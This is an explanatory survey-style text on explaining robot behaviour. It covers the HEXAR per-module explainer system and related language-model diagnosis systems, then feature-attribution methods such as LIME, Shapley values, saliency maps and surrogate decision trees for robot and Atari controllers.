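A behaviour tree can show which check stopped a robot from approaching a visitor, but not what happened inside a skill that runs on other software. A home robot may combine a route planner, a speech program and a trained classifier, and one method of explanation is unlikely to suit them all. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each module of a home robot its own explainer, a program that answers questions about that module alone. A selector chooses the explainer for each question. Three of the team, Love, Andriella and Alenyà, also developed the counterfactual search for behaviour trees.

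HEXAR is an add-on that reads the logs and messages a robot already produces, so the robot's own software stays the same. It was tested on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm.

### Five modules and five explainers

| Module | What it does | How its explainer works |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Turns a request into a sequence of skills | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors in the plan and the status of each skill |
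| Navigation | Drives the robot between rooms | A language model reads filtered navigation logs, along with examples of typical problems |
| Ask human for help | Finds a person, approaches, asks for help and checks that they have given it | The counterfactual search finds what would have had to be different |
| Text to speech | Speaks | A fixed message reports that the speech ran out of time |
| Pizza recommender | Suggests a pizza from the available ingredients, using a small trained classifier | LIME, a feature attribution method, finds the ingredient that mattered most |

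Love and colleagues chose different methods on purpose, to show that HEXAR can combine them.

The selector first looks up the robot's latest plan and the result of each skill in it. If the plan is invalid, it calls the planner's explainer, and if a skill failed, it calls the explainer for that skill. If it finds neither problem, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the user's question. The selector needs this fallback because people also ask about behaviour that was slow, clumsy or normal.

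### Why the coffee did not arrive

Somebody asks the robot to bring coffee from the kitchen to the living room. The robot is plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation, so it stays where it is. The user asks, "Why didn't you bring it?" The question mentions neither navigation nor charging, and most users would not know that the robot has a navigation module. HEXAR answers it in four steps:

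1. The selector looks up the latest plan and finds that the navigation skill failed.
2. It calls the navigation explainer and passes on the task, the result of each skill and the period in which the task ran.
3. The explainer takes the navigation logs and removes repetitive and irrelevant lines.
4. A language model reads the remaining lines, with the examples of typical problems, and writes the answer.

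The answer was "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation." This gives the root cause, so the user knows what to do about it. It does not explain the rule, which presumably stops the robot from dragging its cable across the room.

For comparison, the researchers had all five explainers answer the same question and used a language model to merge their answers. The merged answer also named the charger, but it included the false claim that the plan was wrong because the robot had tried to go straight to the living room without collecting the coffee. An engineer who believed this would have looked for a fault in a planner that had worked correctly.

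### The experiment

Love and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios based on a study, led by Wachowiak, of when people want explanations from robots. Eight were about asking for help, six about navigation, four about planning, one about speech and one about pizza. In one scenario, a person agrees to help but never confirms having done so. In another, the robot drives normally but the user wonders about its speed.

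The researchers worded the user's request in three ways for each scenario and ran all 60 versions on the physical robot in a studio flat. They then asked the system three questions about each recording, ranging from "What happened?" to specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" They also put these 180 questions to two alternative systems, a single language model that read all the logs and the version in which every explainer answered.

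| | HEXAR | One model reads all the logs | All explainers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the root cause and contained nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time to answer | 1.73 seconds | 7.86 seconds | 10.05 seconds |

The two alternatives were about equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. When all the explainers answered, 92% of the merged answers named the root cause but only 67% were fully accurate, so 25% combined the right cause with something false. By the same subtraction, the figure was 7% for the single model and 4% for HEXAR. The single model more often missed the cause altogether, in 27% of its answers.

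Most of the false statements in the merged answers came from the planner's explainer, which found faults in sound plans. The question may have encouraged this, since a language model that sees only a plan and is asked why the coffee did not arrive may blame something in the plan even when the plan was fine. The model that merged the answers had instructions to select the relevant information, so it may have kept a supposed fault, such as a missing trip to the kitchen, because it sounded relevant.

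The single model had to find the cause in raw data from the whole robot. It had the most trouble with failures to get help from a person. The cause of such a failure may be a relationship between two numbers, such as the person's distance from the robot and the maximum distance at which the robot can ask for help, and the log may not state that relationship explicitly. The counterfactual search is better suited to finding such causes.

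Other teams have also found that extra information makes explanations worse. *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules* (Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues) describes RACCOON, which answers questions about a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A classifier picks up to three relevant types of information, the corresponding modules describe their current state in words, and one language model answers from those descriptions. When the language model received every module's description instead, the mean response time rose from 3.99 to 9.35 seconds and fewer answers were truthful. But the truthfulness result is based on only 12 questions, marked by one of the researchers.

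*Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) reports a larger effect with drones and wheeled robots. Asking a model every four seconds what might go wrong produced 30 to 40 possible hazards in a 40-second run, and only one (under 5%) was the real cause. When the system instead isolated the moment of the disturbance and asked only about that, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about two suggestions each time, and 83% were right. *RoboGaze* (2026) uses six specialist programs to look for different kinds of failure. Running all six on every segment of a recording produced unreliable diagnoses, so it now runs at most three.

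### The one wrong selection

HEXAR's selector picked the right explainer for 179 of the 180 questions. The exception was a user's question, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", from a scenario in which the robot had to deliver a book there but its plan left out the drive.

The selector's first rule apparently detected no error, since the robot had carried out the steps it was given and each was a valid skill. The language model therefore chose the explainer, and it picked the navigation one, probably because the question was about going somewhere. But the robot had never tried to drive to the living room, so the navigation logs contained no failed attempt to explain. HEXAR replied that it did not have enough information, which was better than inventing an obstacle, although the user learned nothing.

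### How demanding the test was

The researchers caused every fault themselves by shortening the time limit for speech, putting obstacles in the robot's way and inserting faulty plans by hand. They therefore knew each fault's root cause and could check whether an explanation was true, instead of asking people whether it sounded convincing.

However, the explainers suited the test unusually well. The speech explainer can report only that the robot ran out of time, which is what happened in the only speech scenario. Similarly, the navigation explainer received a long list of possible problems. HEXAR would probably do worse on faults that its designers did not expect. The faulty plans were also artificial, so the planner's explainer could describe what was wrong with a plan but not why a planner would have produced it.

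The 180 questions are less varied than the number suggests, because each scenario accounts for nine of them. If an explainer could not handle one scenario at all, HEXAR's score would fall by

9 ÷ 180 = 5 percentage points

Three of the researchers scored the answers independently, without being told which system had produced each one, and disagreed on about 1% of them. Hiding the source was a reasonable safeguard against bias, although a scorer who had helped to build HEXAR might have recognised the style of its answers. No users took part, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anybody.

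The choice of language model probably had more influence on the result. Love and colleagues used phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, to show that HEXAR can run on an ordinary graphics card in a private home. Phi4 is now about two years old, and a current large model would probably find more of the causes buried in a long log. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) tested larger models on questions about how the parts of three ROS systems were connected. The models averaged 98% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes. Describing how a robot's software fits together is easier than diagnosing a fault, but these results suggest that the gap between HEXAR and the single model would shrink if both used a current large model. HEXAR might still be faster and cheaper, since its models process less text.

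### One language model for the whole robot

With a single language model, engineers don't have to build an explainer for each module or update it when the module changes. In the HEXAR experiment, the single model was competitive on planning, navigation, speech and pizza. It fell behind mainly on questions about asking for help, which made up 40% of the total, so the gap would have been smaller with fewer of them.

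The single model also received largely unprocessed data, whereas other systems summarise the data first. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts a robot's camera images, sounds and gripper readings into text at three levels of detail. The most detailed level lists the relevant objects at each moment, with their states and relative positions. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed, and the top level keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal, such as "pick up pot".

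A language model, GPT-4, then outputs yes or no for whether the robot achieved each subgoal, in order. If the output is no, the program gives GPT-4 the middle-level summary up to that point and prompts it for the cause. If the robot achieved every subgoal but still failed the task, the program prompts GPT-4 to identify what was wrong with the plan.

In one simulated run, a robot had to boil water. At 44 seconds it tried to put the pot on the stove, but its gripper was empty. GPT-4 traced the failure to 36 seconds, when the robot had dropped the pot. HEXAR's selector would have looked for the skill that failed, and might have called an explainer that covered only putting the pot down. A summary of the whole run makes it easier to connect a failure with an earlier event in a different skill.

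Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones. In simulation, people judged 88% of its explanations of failed actions and 84% of its explanations of faulty plans to be correct and informative. In the real kitchen, the figures were 69% and 79%. REFLECT had perfect information about objects in simulation, but in the real kitchen it had to recognise them from images. Without sound, REFLECT explained only 50% of the failed actions in the real kitchen, because a falling object is often easier to hear than to see.

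In the real-world test, REFLECT could explain that an object had fallen but not why a controller had acted as it did, because a person operated the arm by remote control and acted out the failures. The researchers also found REFLECT less effective for faults in low-level control, because its summary includes objects and their positions but few details of how the arm moved.

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds more of the robot's internal data. Its system, RONAR, summarises the camera images, joint positions and progress through the plan, then combines the three summaries into a running commentary. An owner can choose a version that mentions only problems, and an engineer can choose one with exact joint readings. The team recorded 70 runs of household tasks on a real autonomous robot. RONAR explained the failures better than REFLECT did, but REFLECT had to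 work without sound because the robot had no microphone.

RONAR keeps a moment if the picture or the joints have changed enough, or if the robot has started a new step. With the paper's settings, it kept about 30 of the 1,018 moments in an average run. These included one within 1.5 seconds of the failure in only 62% of cases. In the other 38%, the language model had to infer the failure from what happened before and after. Designers of robot flight recorders face the same problem when they choose how often to save a picture.

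*KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) works from video alone. It picks out frames with a lot of movement and adds a simple overhead sketch of where the objects are. With this help, a small vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, detected 88% of simulated failures, up from 52%. It was much worse at identifying the type of failure, which it got right in only 44% of simulated cases and 43% of real ones.

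Even recognising failure can be difficult. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects, and three quarters of the failures were unstaged. The vision-language models tested tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. A system like REFLECT, which first checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal, would then miss the real failure and might blame the plan.

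### Limiting what the model can say

A language model can also mistake what is visible in the room for what the robot has detected. Bustamante and colleagues describe a case where the camera image contains a microwave, but the software that locates objects has missed it. A model that sees only the image would answer that the robot has located the microwave. That answer sounds right to anyone looking at the microwave, but it hides why the robot cannot open it. RACCOON answers from the robot's own list of objects, so it correctly reports that the robot has not located one. On 63 such questions, 92% of RACCOON's answers matched the robot's internal records, compared with 32% for a model that saw only the images.

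*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) narrows the possible answers further. When a user asks their wheelchair robot why it cannot do something, a language model searches the robot's records in a fixed order. It checks whether the records include that type of object, whether the action is possible after all, whether the robot has located the object and, finally, whether a condition for the action is missing, such as holding a bottle before pouring from it. If it finds no missing condition, it tells the user that the robot has never learned the action.

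This method correctly explained every case of a missing object but only 79% of cases of a missing condition. Many of the mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet was called "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes misread this as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92%. Messages between modules are therefore readable only if the programmers chose readable names, which is also true of the nodes in a behaviour tree.

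In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines types of things and the relationships between them, to decide the content of an explanation before they use the language model. In their experiment, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 computer drive cases, and the robot passed a case to the person whenever it was unsure. For each of 18 runs, the researchers extracted the total time, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot was unsure (which they called the cost).

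A program then works out which values are typical. It sorts the 18 values for time, for example, and finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of them:

0.68 × 18 = 12.24, so the range must contain 13 values

A run is typical only if its time, number of inspections and cost all fall within their ranges. Logical rules add comparisons between runs, such as which was faster. Another program then writes out all the facts about a pair of runs in clumsy but accurate sentences, and a language model rewrites them, with instructions to shorten and simplify the text while keeping its meaning. In one resulting explanation, the first run took 28.20 units of time and cost 0, the second took 40.35 units and cost 3, and only the first was typical.

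The 18 runs form 153 pairs. At the highest level of detail, the language model's rewriting cut the average length from 1,789 words to 132. The model could introduce an error, because no program checks the new text against the facts. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured how well the rewriting preserved meaning by comparing how often each word occurred before and after. "The first run was faster than the second" and "the second run was faster than the first" would get a perfect score on this measure, although they contradict each other. A better test would check each number and comparison in the new text against the ontology.

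The facts also explain less than HEXAR's answers do. They include how often the robot was unsure about a case, but not why. An answer takes roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which would be slow in conversation. The researchers have not tested the explanations on users.

### Several faults at once, and faults nobody logged

Each of HEXAR's 20 scenarios had one main cause. The design allows the selector to call several explainers and merge their answers, but the version Love and colleagues tested always calls just one. If the robot were plugged in and its plan also left out the trip to the kitchen, the user would hear about one fault, fix it and find that the robot still did not bring the coffee. A user at home could ask again, but an accident investigator would need both causes from the start.

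Calling the explainers for all the failed modules, and no others, might solve this without adding much irrelevant information, but nobody has tested it on HEXAR. Researchers often simplify the problem by naming only one cause per failure. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, a 2026 study of robots that move around and handle objects, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each failed run three times, and three people checked its suggestions and chose a primary cause. If a robot eventually picked up an object but failed to put it down, they attributed the failure to putting it down. This makes failures easier to count, but it could hide a poor grip that made the object hard to place. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), on robots that use tools with two hands, does include failures with several simultaneous causes, because the right repair depends on identifying them.

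The module that reports a failure may not be the one at fault, either. HEXAR's skill for asking for help uses both navigation and speech, so an obstacle can make it fail. Sometimes no module reports a failure. In the Tempe crash, each stage of Uber's software kept producing output, and the error lay in how the prediction stage used the labels it received. A selector that looked for a failed module might have found none. *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by examining the handoffs between a robot's reasoning, its skills and the control of its body. It sorts handoff errors into five types, each with its own repair.

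A fault that the logs don't record is even harder to explain. If the robot's speaker came loose, the speech program could finish on time and report success while the user heard nothing. HEXAR's speech explainer has no message for this, and a language model reading the logs would find only evidence that the robot had spoken. It might attribute the silence to something else in the logs. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the information a robot provides can limit the quality of its explanations, and recommend recording key events from its sensors, motors and decisions even when no explainer needs them yet.

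A user can sometimes supply information missing from the log. When the robot that Besch and colleagues tested gives a plainly wrong reason, the user can object, for example by saying "But the microwave is open!" The robot then corrects its record and offers the action again. This works for errors that the user can see, provided the user is right.

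## Scoring the inputs of a learned controller

HEXAR, the home robot's explanation system, used a feature attribution method called LIME to find the ingredient that mattered most in a pizza recommendation. Researchers have also tried LIME and similar methods on the programs and networks that control steering, braking and gripping. These methods change a controller's inputs and measure what happens to its output, so engineers can use them even on an end-to-end controller, which has no readable messages between modules.

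### LIME: a simple model of one decision

Take a controller that sets a robot's braking force from two conditions:

| Obstacle near? | Speed high? | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 |

The robot is moving fast towards a nearby obstacle and brakes with a force of 9. How much of that force is due to the obstacle, and how much to the speed?

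Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME imitates the controller with a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one in question:

1. The program makes altered copies of the input with some parts removed. If the input is a picture, it greys out random patches.
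2. It runs the controller on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives the copies that are most like the original the most influence.
4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a sum in which each part of the input has its own number. These numbers are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

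Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of x the copy keeps. The controller's output is f(z), and the simple model's is g(z′). D measures how far the copy is from the original, σ sets how quickly a copy loses influence with distance, and Ω penalises complicated models.

For the braking controller, suppose that removing a condition halves a copy's influence. The best fit is then

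force ≈ −2.67 + 6 × (obstacle near) + 5 × (speed high)

so the obstacle scores 6 and the speed scores 5. The formula gives 8.33 for the actual situation instead of 9, and an impossible negative force when neither condition holds. If all four rows of the table have equal influence, the scores fall to 5 and 4, although the controller is the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple sum that fits a controller whose output changes in complicated ways even close to x. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting introduces uncertainty. For example, a picture has too many combinations of patches to try them all, so LIME takes a random sample, and a second sample may produce different scores.

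### Shapley values: sharing out the output

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the players could have joined. For input i out of N inputs, the share is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is any group of the other inputs, |S| is its size and v(S) is the controller's output when only the inputs in S are present. Two inputs can join in two orders, so each order counts for half:

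- Near obstacle: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (9 − 1) = 5
- High speed: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (9 − 2) = 4

The shares add up to the full force of 9. But the obstacle alone produces a force of only 2, and the speed alone produces 1. The remaining force appears only when both conditions hold:

9 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 6

Shapley values split this interaction equally between the two inputs, so the final scores do not show it. A second controller might add 5 for a near obstacle and 4 for a high speed, with no interaction, and have identical scores. Yet removing the obstacle would reduce the first controller's force from 9 to 1 and the second's from 9 to 4. To calculate that counterfactual, an engineer needs the interaction as well as the scores. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) calculates both for a robot arm.

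Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into a popular explanation method called SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, its score must not fall.

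*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open the choice of v, the output when some inputs are missing. A distance sensor always gives some reading, so the engineer has to choose a value to replace a "missing" reading, and different replacements can produce different scores. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A controller with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of these.

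### Blurring the screen of an Atari game

A saliency map highlights the important regions of a picture. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most experiments with saliency maps for controllers used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s video game console. The networks that play these games learn by reinforcement learning, trial and error with rewards. Like an end-to-end robot controller, they turn images into actions, and each action affects the next image.

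Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring one small region of the screen at a time. They avoided grey squares because a square adds edges and colours of its own. For a region centred on the pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance. The region's score is half the squared change in the network's output:

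S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π is the set of numbers the network computes for the possible moves just before it converts them into probabilities. The researchers scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needed 256 altered copies instead of 6,400. They made a second map for the network's estimate of its future score.

In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the network beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Before that shot, the map highlighted little except the network's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the network had a memory of earlier ones, so it may instead have relied on where the ball had been. In a preliminary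 test, the researchers shrank the numbers in the network's memory by 1%, which affected its choice of move most just before the ball reached the paddle. This suggests that the memory mattered at that point, but it doesn't show that the memory held the ball's position. As they point out, the network may be most sensitive to any change at that moment.

Their best check tested the maps against a cause they had planted. They trained some networks on frames where a few pixels at the top revealed which move an expert network would choose, and trained control networks on frames where those pixels were random. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. The maps also helped some non-experts. Of 31 students, 35.5% identified the control network's strategy as the more robust after watching videos of the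 two networks, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps.

This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a crude shortcut. It is weaker evidence for the explanations of strategy, such as the one for Pong, because the researchers did not know the right answer in those cases.

### Changing the game to test the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps to explain how a network played. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

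Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves. They trained networks to play two games, using a version of the software that let the researchers move objects directly. The software rendered each altered scene normally, without blurs or grey patches. The researchers made three kinds of saliency map for each scene.

The first test involved Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also have highlighted a tunnel elsewhere. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker for shifts in one direction and stronger for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original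 highlighting.

In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score display, made it count down from 3,000 or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the network's play to different degrees but hardly changed the highlighting of the score. Measurements over 1,000 frames also did not support the impression that enemies stood out more when they were near the player, and moving the enemies barely changed their highlighting.

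Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring a network's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. Their results do not show that the maps were wrong about individual frames, since blurring the tunnel did change the output and the displayed score did affect how the network played. The mistake was to conclude from the tunnel's importance in particular frames that the network aims at tunnels, which is a prediction about scenes nobody had tested. The experiments covered only two games and one kind of network, but an engineer could easily make the same mistake with a robot, such as by covering one coat in a doorway and concluding that the robot stops for coats in general.

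*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning networks mainly to explore, and proposes measuring the maps systematically during training. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a stricter test in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They recreated the Atari console in software so exactly that its memory and screen matched those of a reference program in all 64 games. Because they know every step from the joystick to the screen, they can check an explanation of the console against the real mechanism. They have not yet used this to test explanations of a trained player, whose network's inner workings would still be unknown.

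### Tests on current robot controllers

Some recent studies have run the kind of follow-up experiment that Atrey and colleagues found missing. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). They made 100 copies of the robot's camera images with random patches blurred, and scored each patch by how much the robot's commanded movement changed when it was blurred. They then calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches showed background, such as walls and reflections.

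They compared this share with the robot's success rate on 41 simulated tasks, 23 of which were not in its training data. The more the robot relied on the background, the less often it succeeded, with a correlation of −0.77. That was the strongest result from five definitions of "highest-scoring", so it may somewhat overstate the relationship. It also does not prove that the background caused the failures, because an unfamiliar task could make a robot both fail more often and respond more to irrelevant things. Each explanation took about 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for one of the robot's decisions, so the method suits an engineer examining a log better than a robot that has to answer immediately.

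*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) tested faithfulness more directly. It scored image patches for Evo-1, a small VLA, then hid the highest-scoring patches while a simulated robot carried out the whole task. If the scores were faithful, hiding these patches should make the robot fail more often than hiding random ones. A second test kept only the highest-scoring patches and hid the rest.

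They compared their method with an average of the network's attention weights, which control how strongly each patch feeds into the calculation of a movement. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed in two sets of tests, called Meta-World and LIBERO:

| Test | Random patches | Attention weights | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
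| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |

Both methods did much better than chance, so their scores identify parts of the image that the robot needs. GRAF-VLA did better in Meta-World, but the simpler method did better in these two LIBERO tests. Agrawal and colleagues had also tuned their own method's settings on separate runs of the same kind of test, but not the other method's.

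The maps sometimes highlighted corners of the image that had nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of such networks to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If they are right, the highlighting shows where the network stores the information rather than where in the room it came from, and a person who took the map literally would inspect the wrong part of the room.

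### Uses on arms, drones and ships

*Explaining Local Path Plans Using LIME* (Halilovic and Lindner, 2022) applied LIME to the planner that guides a robot around nearby obstacles. Halilović and Krivić (2024) then trained an image generator on LIME's results to produce similar pictures fast enough for a moving robot. The generator approximates LIME, which itself approximates the planner, so an error in either step could make the picture misrepresent the planner. Comparing the generator's pictures with LIME's would not detect errors in LIME's own approximation.

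Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, calculated Shapley values for the controller of a robot arm that pulls a lever. The controller had 20 inputs and four outputs, and it learned in simulation before running on a physical arm. Remman and Lekkas wanted to know whether it had learned behaviour that fitted human intuition. Comparing an explanation with intuition is a sensible way to look for strange behaviour, but it does not test whether the explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation would look wrong if the controller did depend on an irrelevant joint.

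*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) uses a faster approximation of Shapley values to explain a drone's controller. The approximation needs its own check because it can differ from the exact values, which may themselves describe the controller poorly. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) notes that SHAP takes a great deal of computation, and instead approximates a ship-docking network as a whole with linear model trees, which are easier to read.

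### Decision trees that imitate a controller

An imitation of this kind is called a surrogate model. LIME builds a new one for every decision, while a surrogate for a whole controller has to cover many situations. A common choice is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the obstacle is closer than one metre, and ends in a command. The trees for the docking ship end in simple formulas instead, because a ship's controls can take any value within a range.

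To build a surrogate, an engineer records the controller's inputs and outputs and trains the tree to reproduce them. She then measures how often the two agree on records that she kept out of the training:

agreement = number of matching commands ÷ number of records

For commands that are numbers, such as a motor's power, she would measure the average difference instead.

High agreement can be misleading if the interesting behaviour is rare. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions and stops in 100 of them. A tree that always outputs "drive" would agree with the controller 99% of the time and explain none of the stops. The engineer should measure agreement separately for each command. She should also let the tree drive the robot in a simulator, where small differences between its commands and the controller's can lead the robot into situations that the controller never reached.

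In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues tried a surrogate tree on unmanned boats. The software they imitated followed fixed rules and was not a neural network, which probably made it easier to copy. The tree used five facts, including the current objective and whether the boat had found an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours the boat would choose. It was about 90% accurate on data from ten simulated missions and 99% on 1,331 records from a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston.

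The real trial was easier in one respect, because the boats never had to hold their position, which the tree sometimes misidentified in simulation. Many records from the same mission are also nearly identical, so the 1,331 records are weaker evidence than 1,331 independent records would be.

Even a tree that predicts every behaviour correctly may do so for different reasons than the robot's. In one simulated case, the tree's prediction depended on the boat's progress, its current objective and whether that objective had changed. SHAP attributed the same prediction to the current objective alone. The prediction was also wrong, because the boat had already begun its survey, and it produced a false explanation. The researchers suspect that their data lacked one of the facts the boat's software used.

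Agreement measures only whether a surrogate gives the same commands as the controller, which it may do for different reasons. To test whether the reasons match, an engineer could change the answer to one of the tree's questions, keep everything else the same, and see whether the original controller changes its command too.

### Sensors that nearly always agree

If a controller simply adds up its inputs, and the inputs are independent, each input's contribution is unambiguous. But a robot's sensor readings are rarely independent. For example, two neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same object, and the angles of an arm's joints determine where its gripper is.

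Suppose that beams A and B always give the same reading and that they detect an obstacle half the time. The controller brakes with a force of 8 when A detects one, and ignores B. The average force, which serves as the baseline, is 4. Now the robot brakes for an obstacle that both beams have detected, and an engineer calculates the Shapley values of A and B. She can fill in a missing reading in two ways:

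| Substitute for a missing reading | Output with only A known | Output with only B known | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate it from the other beam | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick one at random | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP in the first way. This way gives B half the credit because B reveals what A must have detected. The second way correctly shows that the controller ignores B, so it is better for finding faults in the controller. But it tests the controller on combinations that never occur, such as an obstacle in front of A but not B.

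*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) compares marginal Shapley values with causal ones, which take account of how inputs affect each other. A simpler remedy is to treat neighbouring beams as a single input, much as LIME groups pixels into patches. The grouped score is more reliable, but it can't show that one beam in the group is faulty.

Methods that remove one input at a time also misjudge sensors that agree. If the controller brakes when either of two beams detects an obstacle, and both do, removing one beam changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this mistake because they also include the case where both beams are missing, which gives each beam half the credit.

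### Pictures that no camera would take

A blurred patch or grey square can create an image unlike anything in the controller's training. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may then be meaningless. In the doorway example, the robot started moving when the engineer covered the coat with a grey square. Perhaps it no longer detected the coat, or the grey square looked like open floor.

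One reply is to repeat the test with different substitutes. Kim and Park replaced the robot's camera images with an average image, plain grey, a blur and random noise. The resulting input rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, and the three most important inputs were mostly the same. This makes it less likely that one odd substitute produced the result, although all four could mislead the controller in a similar way. *VLA-Trace* (2026) hides objects, grippers, robot bodies and backgrounds, and it also interprets each drop in performance in light of what was hidden and what replaced it.

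Changing the scene itself is safer, because the camera then records a normal image. The engineer can take the coat off the door and send the robot down the corridor again, or do the same in a simulator. But a physical change can alter more than she intended. Removing the coat also uncovers the door handle and lets more light through, so she might need a third run with something else hanging there.

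### One instant or the whole task

A score for a single image shows what affected the next command, but it may reveal little about why a robot took a particular route or why it failed 20 seconds later. In the GRAF-VLA study, attention weights usually did slightly better than Agrawal and colleagues' own method when they measured only how far hiding patches changed the next planned movements in Meta-World, but their method was clearly better when they let the robot act on the altered images for the whole task.

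Kim and Park therefore score inputs by their effect on the final result. They take a successful rollout by a simulated robot arm and divide it into three to six phases at points where the arm's movements change. In each phase the robot has four inputs: an outside camera, a camera on its wrist, readings of its own position, and the written instruction. They replace some of these inputs in some phases, rerun the entire task and record whether the robot succeeds. In the Shapley formula, v(S) becomes the probability of success when only the inputs in S are intact.

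With five phases, there are 5 × 4 = 20 inputs to score. Trying every combination would again take more than a million runs, so the program samples 128 random orders, which takes

128 × 21 = 2,688 runs

In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases, which a single score for each input across the whole task would not have shown. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most near the beginning, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later.

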